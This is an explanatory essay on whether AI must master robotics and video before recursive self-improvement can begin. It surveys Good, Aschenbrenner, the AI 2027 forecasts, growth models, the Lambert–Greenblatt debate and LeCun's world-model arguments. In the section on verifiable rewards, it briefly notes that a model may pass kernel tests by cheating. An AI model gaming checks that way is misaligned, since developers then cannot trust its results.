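# Whether AI for robotics and video must be solved before recursive self-improvement can begin

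## What the claim says and how it can be read

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones. On one view, this process cannot begin until AI has mastered seeing, moving and handling things in the physical world. Video and robotics take more data and computing power to scale than text does, so those who hold this view think the start is a long way off. The opposing view is that AI research happens on computers, and that systems built mainly on language and code could automate it while robots still struggle with household chores.

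Much of the disagreement comes from the words "begin" and "solved". Each has a less demanding and a more demanding meaning, and the claim can be obviously false or quite plausible depending on which the speaker intends.

### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Vinge (1993) kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *The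 Coming Technological Singularity*. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's mechanism back to 1959 and notes that in 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long.

Good believed that building the first such machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, and he guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The abstract also mentions the "physical embodiment" of memory and meaning. This refers to how a brain or a machine physically stores what it knows, though a modern reader could easily take it for an early call for robots.

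The original argument starts with a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity. That is more than recursive self-improvement needs, since AI research is only one such activity. Recent versions require less. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from Good onwards, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that describes AI that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. Because these workers are remote, the AI would only have to do work that can be done with a keyboard and a screen, and would not have to handle anything in the building.

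The argument also goes too far in concluding that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines could design better machines without an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some input to the research runs short.

### What "begin" could mean

The argument is older than the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised in the 2000s. He had in mind a "seed AI", a program that understands and modifies itself. People now use "self" more loosely, and the phrase usually means that a company's current models help build its next ones. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls it "easy RSI" when AI systems replace human AI researchers, and "hard RSI" when a system rewrites its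 own design while keeping its memories and goals.

Even the looser usage covers different meanings. In a research note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of its researchers observe that some writers use RSI for any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for a process that no longer involves people. These senses are easily confused. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term to AI "speeding up the research and development of AI itself", but the article opens with a forecast of something very different: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

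Recursive self-improvement can take two forms. In the *assisted loop*, AI speeds up the building of its successors while people direct the work. In the *self-sustaining loop*, AI's contribution keeps progress accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

The assisted loop has already begun. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

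For the self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues give an exact condition. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which goes up as the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) needed to reach a given level of capability goes down. Let $\dot{A}$ be the rate at which research improves it, and $C$ the capabilities of AI systems. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ changes when $X$ rises by 1%. With human labour and compute held fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates by itself when

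$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, without AI's help. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The product represents the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models find better algorithms. In an invented example where the first term is 0.4, a loop that adds 0.5 brings the sum to 0.9, and the growth rate falls over time. If the loop adds 0.7 instead, the sum is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. In the economists' own calibration, which they describe as back-of-the-envelope, the feedback is currently below the threshold but strengthening.

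Full automation is separate from either form. Anthropic reserves the term RSI for a system that can design and develop its own successor autonomously. Progress in a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if discoveries got harder fast enough. With a fixed human staff, progress could in principle accelerate, as long as the staff weren't limiting it.

If "begin" refers to the assisted loop, the claim is false, because AI already helps to build AI without anyone first having built a competent household robot. It is still an open question whether the self-sustaining loop has to wait for robotics and video.

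### The kinds of model

A *language-only model* works only with text and code. A *multimodal model* also takes in or produces images, sound or video. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes the vision-language model, a type of multimodal model that robot makers have adopted. It joins a language model to a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the language model can process alongside words. Such a model can list the dirty dishes in a photograph of a kitchen, but it has no way of physically washing them.

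*Embodied AI* senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a self-driving car or a humanoid robot. One way to control a robot is with a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction ("put the cup in the sink") and outputs movements of the robot's joints. The robot moves briefly, the cameras supply new images, and the model outputs the next movements. Helix, from the robot company Figure AI, is one such model for humanoid robots.

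A *world model* predicts how a scene or environment will change, often in response to actions. Given a cup at the edge of a table and a push to the left, a good world model predicts that the cup will end up on the floor. A robot's control system can use these predictions to compare possible movements before making any of them, and developers can use the model to train a robot without its mistakes causing damage. Developers already do this with what Sexton describes as "digital twins", simulations such as Nvidia's Isaac Sim in which a virtual copy of the robot trains under physics written by programmers. A world model instead has to learn physics from data, much of it video, which is one reason people tend to discuss video and robotics together.

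### What "solved" could mean

None of these technologies will be solved at a single moment. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that stories about an intelligence explosion usually have powerful AI "solve robotics" without specifying what needs solving. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also uses the phrase, and Nautilus has to guess that he means recognising objects in any environment and doing all kinds of tasks without human intervention.

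How much delay the claim implies depends on the threshold for calling robotics solved. Sexton noted in 2025 that robots could already do some basic cleaning and put away groceries. If that is enough, robotics is more or less solved and the claim implies no delay. But Sexton also warns about "fat tails", situations that are each rare but common when taken together. A robot that has practised putting away groceries will eventually encounter a split bag of flour, a toddler on the floor, or a fridge that opens the other way.

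A more demanding and more useful threshold for robotics would be a robot that can run an unfamiliar household for weeks without human intervention. A comparable threshold for video would be a model that can learn a new skill by watching, as a person might learn to tie a knot from a short clip. These achievements are separate, because a model might demonstrate what it learned only by explaining the knot correctly in writing, without controlling a robot, and a robot could learn to run a household entirely from data other than video.

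A higher threshold for "solved" supports the forecast of a long delay by pushing the date further off, but makes it harder to believe that recursive self-improvement depends on reaching that threshold. For example, it is easy to accept that an AI that does research must be able to read a graph, but much harder to see why it must be able to load a dishwasher.

### Three readings of the claim

People can mean at least three things when they say that robotics and video have to come first.

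The *grounding reading* holds that a system that has only processed text cannot become the sort of general reasoner that does original research, because it lacks grounding or has a poor version of it. Grounding is the link between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for. The system would first have to learn from the physical world, through sight or through a body. If this is right, no amount of skill at coding would be enough to start the self-sustaining loop.

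On the *task reading*, the claim is about the work of AI research, some of which may need eyes or hands, such as judging whether a generated video looks right or replacing a failed part in a data centre. A *bottleneck task* is one that AI cannot do and that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other tasks become. By Amdahl's law, from computer science, if 5% of the work stays at human speed, the whole process can become at most 20 times faster, even if the other 95% takes no time. The claim holds on this reading only if the physical tasks are a sizeable share of the work and people cannot keep up with them. It does not depend on any assumption about how minds work.

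On the *supply reading*, the loop can start in software, with AI improving algorithms, data and code on existing chips, but it cannot continue for long without more chips, electricity and outside data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that a better model can go back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Strictly speaking, this reading departs from the original claim, because the loop begins before robotics is solved and stalls later. It also needs a further argument that making more chips requires robots, since chip factories and power stations already run without humanoids.

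The three readings place the obstacle at different points in the model of Cunningham and colleagues. In the grounding reading, capabilities, $C$, have a ceiling. In the task reading, the step from capabilities to new algorithms is weaker. In the supply reading, the objection is to the assumption that compute stays fixed, and algorithms alone are unlikely to carry progress very far.

### Who asserts what

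The full claim is seldom stated outright, but Sexton's memo comes close. Sexton reports that some people consider embodied AI a necessary part of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the memo defines as AI exceeding the intellect of every human, and cites *A Call for Embodied AI*, by Giuseppe Paolo and colleagues, for this view. Sexton then infers that the "singularity", the point at which AI improves itself without human intervention, will not arrive until robots match human spatial understanding and motor skills. But Sexton does not commit to this conclusion, and a couple of sentences later raises the opposite possibility, that the intelligence explosion is already under way.

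The memo's reasoning has two premises, that AGI needs a body and that self-improvement needs AGI. Good's version of the argument for self-improvement assumes something like the second premise, because it starts from a machine that excels at everything intellectual. Newer versions contradict that premise, because they start from a machine that only has to be good at AI research. The first premise alone therefore doesn't imply anything about when RSI begins.

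Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is easy to misquote as saying that robotics must come first. According to SmarterX, his definition of AGI includes physical intelligence and robotics, but that is a view about what counts as AGI. He discussed self-improvement more directly with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Davos in January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei expects a self-improvement loop driven by AI that writes code and does research, while Hassabis is more cautious because coding and mathematics are moving quickly but the natural sciences are harder. Video Highlight's summary of the same conversation, *Google's Demis Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei Debate the World After AGI*, includes a doubt about whether models can fully "close the loop" without AGI, and a remark that areas other than coding may need AGI or physical robotics.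 Doubting how far the loop closes, and in which fields, is a much weaker position than claiming that robots must come first.

Credible researchers have made arguments similar to the task reading, but robotics and vision hardly feature in them. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the things that could slow an intelligence explosion, but they call AI research a "primarily digital" domain. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste", meaning poor judgement about which ideas are worth trying, as an example of what might keep people necessary. Anthropic likewise says that its models still lack research judgement and that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

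Parts of the supply reading are the most widely supported. Chan and colleagues list compute and data among the factors that might slow progress, and Anthropic says chip fabrication or the expansion of the electricity grid might turn out to be the real constraint. Neither concludes that robotics has to come first, and Anthropic expects roughly the reverse, with robotics perhaps following quickly once AI can improve itself.

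### How cost turns the claim into a forecast

The dates attached to the claim come not from any of the three readings but from a separate argument, that video and robotics cost more to scale than text. A person can accept one without the other. For example, someone who accepts the grounding reading but believes that robot data will soon be cheap could expect the self-sustaining loop within a few years. Someone who rejects all three readings could be sure that household robots are decades away and still think this has no bearing on RSI.

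How long high costs would delay recursive self-improvement depends on how the claim is read. On the grounding reading, they delay the start of the self-sustaining loop until AI has learned from the physical world. On the task reading, they delay it only until AI can do the physical tasks that AI research involves. That could happen long before a robot can run a household, and there could be no delay if people keep doing those tasks fast enough. On the supply reading, high costs don't change the starting date, but they limit how far software improvements can go before they need new factories, power stations or data.

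## The case that AI research can be automated without robots or video

The best-known version of this case is in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner argues that AI only has to automate one job, AI research, to transform a great deal soon. He is answering people who doubt this because they think AI would have to do everything, including robotics, which looks especially hard. Researchers at the leading AI companies read papers, come up with a question, write the code for an experiment, interpret the results and start again, all on a computer. An AI could do the same work without being able to move around or handle objects.

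Automating AI research matters more than automating other jobs because AI research produces better AI. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading company when he wrote. They would all have to share the same chips for experiments, so he expected research to go about ten times faster rather than a million times. Algorithms had been getting roughly three times more efficient each year, so ten years of progress in one year would make them about 100,000 times more efficient. He admits the figures are loose, but even a much smaller speed-up would not require robots.

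He also thinks the work is more straightforward than it sounds. For example, one of the decade's biggest advances was simply to add a layer's input back to its output. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) likewise describes most progress as a cycle of scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Clark doubts that AI can have radically new ideas yet, but expects that it could improve itself without them, though more slowly. Both may be making research look easier than it is, because a trick that takes one line to write can still be hard to find, and people tend to remember only the simple tricks that worked.

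### An AI research project, task by task

Listing the tasks in AI research is an easy way to check whether it can all be done on a computer. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from Epoch AI, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. A shorter list is enough to show where the work requires vision or physical action. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of filtering training text makes a language model better at mathematics.

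| Task | What the team handles | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | Prose, equations and tables, plus charts and diagrams | Text, some screen images |
| Choosing a question | Past results, and arguments about what to try next | Text |
| Writing code | The filter, the training script and the tests | Text |
| Launching runs | Commands and configuration files | Text |
| Reading loss curves and figures | The model's error over time, and scores on test problems | Text or screen images |
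| Debugging the cluster | Error logs and status reports from thousands of chips, some of them on dashboards | Text, some screen images |
| Building training environments | Practice problems and the programs that mark them, plus screenshots if the model is learning to use software | Text, some screen images |
| Replacing failed hardware | Chips, cables and power supplies | Physical |

None of these tasks needs video. A team would have to watch clips to build a video generator and would need some robots to develop robots, but it needs neither product to improve a model that writes code and runs experiments.

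The images used in AI research are mostly flat, clear and made by software for people to read. A language-only model can do without many of them. A loss curve, for instance, plots numbers that the training program has already saved to a file, and the model can read the file. Vision matters more when a paper includes a chart without the underlying data, or when a diagram explains something that the text leaves out. A multimodal model then has to read axes, labels and arrows, sometimes quite precisely, but this is still much easier than learning to tie a knot from a video.

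Hardware is the exception, but people already maintain it. Researchers usually run their jobs in data centers they don't need to visit, where technicians replace broken parts. The technicians could probably keep up with faster research, at least while the number of chips stays fixed. The number of failures depends mainly on how many chips are running and how hard, so testing ten times as many good ideas on the same chips wouldn't break ten times as many chips. Software can also move a job to a working machine and restart it from the last saved copy, without waiting for the repair.

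### Why code and mathematics suit trial and error

A task can be entirely digital and still be hard for AI to learn. Code and mathematics have an advantage because developers can train models on them through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the subject of Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025). In this method, a model makes attempts, a program judges whether they succeed, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

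For example, a developer might give a model a piece of faulty software and have it write sixteen repairs. A computer runs the same tests on every repair, so nobody has to read the attempts. If three pass, training makes the model more likely to produce the steps that led to those three, and the process repeats with another fault. In mathematics, a computer can also check attempts without a human reader, by comparing a final answer with the known one or checking each line of a formal proof.

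The attempts are also quick. A short test might take a second, and a company can run thousands at once, each starting from the same state. A physical robot learning to load a dishwasher has to do it in real time, and then someone has to unload the plates before it can try again.

Some AI research, like code, can be checked automatically. One example is writing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. A computer can check that a new kernel gives the right answer and time how long it takes, and Clark notes that this makes kernels unusually suitable for AI. But he also mentions that sometimes the best way to pass a test is to cheat. And many research decisions can't be checked quickly, since it may take months to find out whether an experiment was worth running.

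### From coder to researcher

In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, AI masters the implementation of experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) before their selection (having ideas, deciding which to test and working out what the results imply). Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect this order in *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind the scenario, because code provides more training data and is easier to check. The AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* also thought engineering would be easier to automate than idea generation.

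The forecast begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the company's best coder, works 30 times faster, and can run in large numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that with it, algorithms would improve five times faster than with people alone. They expect a much larger speedup in coding itself, about a hundredfold, but the company would still have to wait for experiments to run, and people would still have to discuss the results and choose what to do next.

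A "superhuman AI researcher" also takes over those choices, which raises the multiplier to 25. The next stage is an AI far better at research than any person, with a multiplier of 250. The last stage in the forecast is a system much better than people at every cognitive task. None of these definitions includes physical skill.

The dates are much less certain than the order. Assuming a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median forecast puts the superhuman researcher in July 2027 and the final system in April 2028. The 80% interval for the final system runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and the forecasters say they rely substantially on intuition. Their group's newer model, published in December 2025 (AI Futures, 2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. Even if progress is slower, coding could still be automated before research judgement,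 because code is easier to check.

### Whether the loop could keep going on the same chips

Progress could slow down even if AI research were fully automated. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine how likely this is in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine a software-only loop, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so progress can come only from better software, including algorithms, training methods and data.

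In their simplified example, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of systems keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

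Everything depends on how quickly the improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson measure this with $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. The loop accelerates if $r$ is above 1. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but a loop whose first doubling took a month would still improve software about 30-fold in its first year. So even a loop that is running down could be fast for a while.

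Eth and Davidson estimate $r$ from historical data on how quickly algorithms improved and how many people worked on them. Their central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation. Preliminary work suggests that $r$ is at least as high for language models as for computer vision. They conclude that $r$ is probably above 1.

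That is some evidence for a self-sustaining loop, but it isn't strong. Counting researchers is a crude measure of effort, and the vision estimate concerns the cost of training models, whereas the simplified example concerns the cost of running them. Researchers in those years also had increasing compute for experiments, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from the added compute. As Epoch AI points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, some algorithmic advances show their benefits only at large scale.

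The estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who put today's feedback below the threshold for acceleration, because Eth and Davidson describe a company in which AI already does all the research.

### Whether a job done at a computer can be learned at one

Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where he infers what people need to have learned for a job from where they do it. A radiologist can read scans from home, but part of that skill may come from having examined patients and talked to surgeons. Novelists need only a keyboard to work, but they learn some of what they write about elsewhere. Human AI researchers also grew up in the physical world, so the fact that they work at a screen doesn't show that a system trained only on digital material could replace them.

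AI research differs from radiology in an important way because the thing it studies is also on the computer. Someone eventually has to examine the patient to find out whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, but a researcher can find out whether a new training method lowers a model's error by running it. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at an AI company who kept suggesting experiments to a senior researcher, who replied that he could already predict the results. The senior researcher had developed this intuition over years of experimenting with models. An AI could get the same kind of practice, and perhaps much more of it.

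Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest how to turn that practice into training. A model could predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or, if its training data ended six months ago, try to pick out the most promising research breakthroughs since then. They admit that reliable answers for such tasks are hard to get. They also give a 30% chance that going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher will take new scientific ideas as well as more engineering.

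Some of what researchers need to know comes from outside the computer. They have to learn what users find helpful, because a model can score better on a test without being more useful. Mechanize argues in *Sweatshop data is over* that experts' tacit knowledge, which people have trouble writing down, now limits AI progress. But users can type their complaints, and experts can mark a model's work or help design its practice problems. Collecting this information may be slow and expensive, but it doesn't require a robot.

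The premise is therefore false as a general rule about office jobs. Within AI research, it looks reasonable for engineering and for experiments with a measurable result, but much less certain for deciding which problems are worth working on. If the grounding reading is right, a language-only model could never make those decisions well.

### Lambert's objections and Greenblatt's replies

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that research judgement will come as quickly as coding did. His team's Tulu 3 paper first proposed the training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he contrasts AI research with the board game Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, trained in an environment that contained only the game, whereas AI research is a much more open system.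 Parts of it have a simple measure of success, such as a model's error, but Lambert doesn't think those parts limit progress now.

He also warns against reading too much into rapidly rising benchmark scores. AI companies treat the popular benchmarks as goals and will pay for new training data that looks nearly identical to them. This weakens arguments that draw heavily on benchmark results, such as Clark's, although Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and bases his argument on the overall trend.

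Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that *AI 2027* already assumes much of what Lambert says. In the scenario, automating implementation makes progress only five times faster, and Greenblatt guesses three. The larger gains come later, when AI can do the whole research job better than people. He thinks people working without AI's help could get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher in three to ten years, rather than thirty. Getting from AlexNet, an early success in image recognition, to GPT-4 took about ten years, although much of that progress came from growing compute. He would also train models on research itself by rewarding ideas that improve performance in small experiments.

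Lambert had also argued that companies wouldn't give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute. Greenblatt answered that they would if the research paid for itself. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 each year, depending on the task, so speeding up that decline could save more compute than the AI researchers used.

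Lambert rejected even the fivefold speed-up, and doubted that the current gains were producing better scientific reasoning or intuition. Greenblatt said this might be their main disagreement, and conceded his estimate of the years needed wasn't well grounded. Greenblatt's reply shows that Lambert's objections are compatible with automating research eventually, but not that good judgement will follow from good coding within a few years. Neither had direct evidence about that.

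In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert says that engineering is becoming automated now and that basic model research will follow, with AI choosing settings and running minor experiments. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because friction builds up as companies add more AI. He says agents are good at improving a single metric, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He also says that in the later stages of training a leading model, over 90% of the challenge is in the last 1–3% of performance.

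He also sees limits to using many agents at once. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for some of this by assuming that 30 times as many AI workers would make only about three times as much progress, and they subtract more because the copies would share blind spots. Having AI assign the tasks would help only if it were good at choosing what to try, and Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem as people.

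A household robot wouldn't remove any of these obstacles. Lambert worries that automated research might fail to discover new paradigms, such as world models, but he doesn't say that AI needs world models before it can start doing research.

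## The case that intelligence must be learned from the physical world

Under the grounding interpretation, a system that has only read about the world lacks the understanding of cause and effect that original research needs, and having a body might help it gain that understanding. The idea is much older than language models, and several well-known AI researchers hold some version of it.

### Learning through a body

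According to the *embodiment hypothesis*, which comes from cognitive science and robotics, intelligence develops through a body's interaction with its surroundings. One argument for it concerns meaning. Someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every definition leads to more characters they can't read. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example to explain the *symbol grounding problem*, which is that symbols connected only to other symbols never acquire a meaning. On this argument, a child can learn what "hot" means by connecting the word to a radiator, but a system that has only text can't connect its words to anything except other words.

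*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) traces a similar view in robotics to Rodney Brooks. He argued in 1991 that intelligence needed only perception and action, and that an internal model of the world was at most a way to make the job manageable.

A recent version of this argument gives more weight to internal models. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. Infants learn a lot by observation before they can move much, and their surprise at magic tricks suggests that they have learned what normally happens. But they learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling until something works, not by copying adults.

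Acting also helps a learner identify causes. A toddler may notice that the light comes on whenever a parent enters the room, but find out why only by pressing the switch. Dupoux and his co-authors say that systems that learn purely by observation struggle to tell correlation from causation. This is as much a problem for learning from video as for learning from text, since a model can't press the switch in a video.

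Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the image collection ImageNet, makes a related case for *spatial intelligence*, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. In a 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*, she argues that language models lack this ability and that world models could provide it. One of her examples is Watson and Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA by building physical models and moving the pieces until they fitted. The example works well for chemistry but may apply less to AI research. AI researchers also use spatial ideas, such as a "loss landscape" with valleys that training descends into, but a real loss landscape can have billions of dimensions, and picturing it as hills can be misleading.

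### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a more technical version of the argument. He left Meta after 12 years to found AMI Labs, a company building world models that has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). He now has a financial interest in being right, although he held the same view long before he founded the company.

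LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts from the observation that people learn to drive with little practice, while machines need a very large number of trials and still drive less reliably. In a passage that *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes, LeCun suggests that humans and many animals learn faster because they learn "internal models of how the world works". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea of internal models to two psychologists, Kenneth Craik in 1943 and Edward Tolman, who showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

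In LeCun's design, one module estimates the current state of the world from the senses. Another proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts their outcome. A cost module then scores that outcome by its distance from the goal and whether it breaks any safety limits. The system searches for a sequence with a low score before acting.

LeCun's (2025) lecture slides, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, illustrate this with a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi, so no level has to plan the whole trip in muscle movements.

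The same slides apply the design to physics. The world model predicts the result of an imagined experiment, and the system looks for an experiment that would confirm or refute a hypothesis. This part of LeCun's proposal is the most closely connected to research, and it reasonably describes what a scientist does. But the design doesn't require the experiment to be physical. If the hypothesis is about a training method, the world model would need to predict the results of training runs.

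LeCun also has a mathematical argument against language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about 0.004%. LeCun concludes that only a major redesign could fix this. The formula assumes that errors are independent, as he notes, and also that nothing later in the answer can repair them. The second assumption fits AI research poorly, because a model that runs its code and reads the error message can correct the line.

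LeCun's list of language models' weaknesses has also changed. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) said that they were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools. By September 2025, his slides mentioned AI systems that do mathematics problems and prove theorems, and he asked where his self-driving car and domestic robot were. He calls this *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines and vice versa. The contrast is good evidence that current AI is missing something, but it is also a difficulty for the grounding reading, because proving theorems looks much more like AI research than driving does, and machines learned to do it first.

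LeCun's public statements have remained just as firm. In a 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and at Brown in 2026 he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". Someone could accept these predictions about human-level intelligence and still expect a narrower system to automate AI research. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, helps this position by arguing that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general, and that AI should specialise. AI research would be an obvious specialty, although the paper also recommends world models for planning and taking on new tasks.

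### Why learning from video is an unsolved problem

If AI has to learn from the physical world, video is the obvious place to start, since a great deal of it already exists. But predicting the next token, the method that worked for text, doesn't carry over easily to video. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is fixed, whereas a video has too many possible next frames to list.

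The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports LeCun's example of a camera panning across a room. The earlier footage doesn't determine what will come into view, so a model that has to predict every pixel produces a blur. This happens because developers usually score such predictions by their average squared error. If the next patch of wall is equally likely to be black or white, the guess with the smallest average squared error is grey, even though the wall is never grey.

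LeCun's solution is the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). An encoder turns the video into a more abstract description, and the model predicts the description of what comes next. When someone drops a bottle of water, the model should predict that the bottle will fall and the water may splash, without predicting where each droplet will go. V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, learns first from ordinary video with parts hidden, and then from video paired with actions, so that it can predict what an action would do. LeCun says that AMI's video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen.

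Some people who expect general AI to be far off think researchers must first solve learning from video. Predicting what a car will do at a red light seems to require knowing that cars stay on the road and that drivers stop for red, so a model that could predict video well would have to acquire a lot of common sense. They conclude that a model that can't learn from video must lack this common sense. That conclusion is weak because a model might also acquire common sense from text, such as a driving manual that explains what a red light means.

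### The bytes that reach a child's eyes

LeCun's best-known argument for sensory data compares the amount of text in a language model's training with the amount of visual data that a child has received by the age of four. For the child, he multiplies waking hours by the number of fibres in the optic nerves and the data each one carries. On his 2025 figures, that gives

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ fibres} \times 1 \text{ byte per second} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

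His 2024 slides have the same calculation with different inputs.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes | $9 \times 10^{13}$ bytes |
| Bytes per second from each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Total visual data by age four | $1.15 \times 10^{15}$ bytes | $1.15 \times 10^{14}$ bytes |
| Visual data divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |

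In 2024 LeCun rounded the ratio to 50 and added that a child takes in more data than a language model's training text contains after 300 hours. On the 2025 figures, this takes about 12,500 hours, or the waking hours of a little over three years. The increase is due partly to the growth in training text, but more to the tenfold cut in the rate for each fibre. The Decoder's figures are inconsistent because it combines the old rate of 20 megabytes per second with the new total of about $10^{14}$ bytes.

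The arithmetic is correct, but it no longer shows that the child has taken in much more data than a language model. A model trained on 39 trillion tokens would have taken in more than the child, but nobody would conclude that it had solved the grounding problem. By 2026, according to The Next Web, LeCun was describing the two amounts as about the same.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this calculation, an infant who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes, the equivalent of well over a billion words of text. Nearly all of that data is repetition, because each moment looks almost exactly like the one before. Text has much less repetition of this kind, so counting bytes overstates how much vision can teach compared with text.

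*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reports that LeCun agrees video is more redundant than text but says self-supervised learning needs that redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a model predicts hidden parts of its data from the visible parts, which only works if the parts are related. Random static has no redundancy, so a model can't learn anything from it. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses video because it compresses well, but it also means that the number of bytes can't settle the argument, because the value of the data depends on how much of its structure is useful for a particular job.

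Comparing word counts favours LeCun's side more. Frank (2023) estimates that a child who hears little language may have heard only about 6 million words by the age of five. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens are about 20 trillion words, over three million times as many. Yet such a child can learn the rules of a new board game, while language models trained on about as much text as a human encounters produce something like incoherent autocomplete. Children must be getting a lot from sources other than words.

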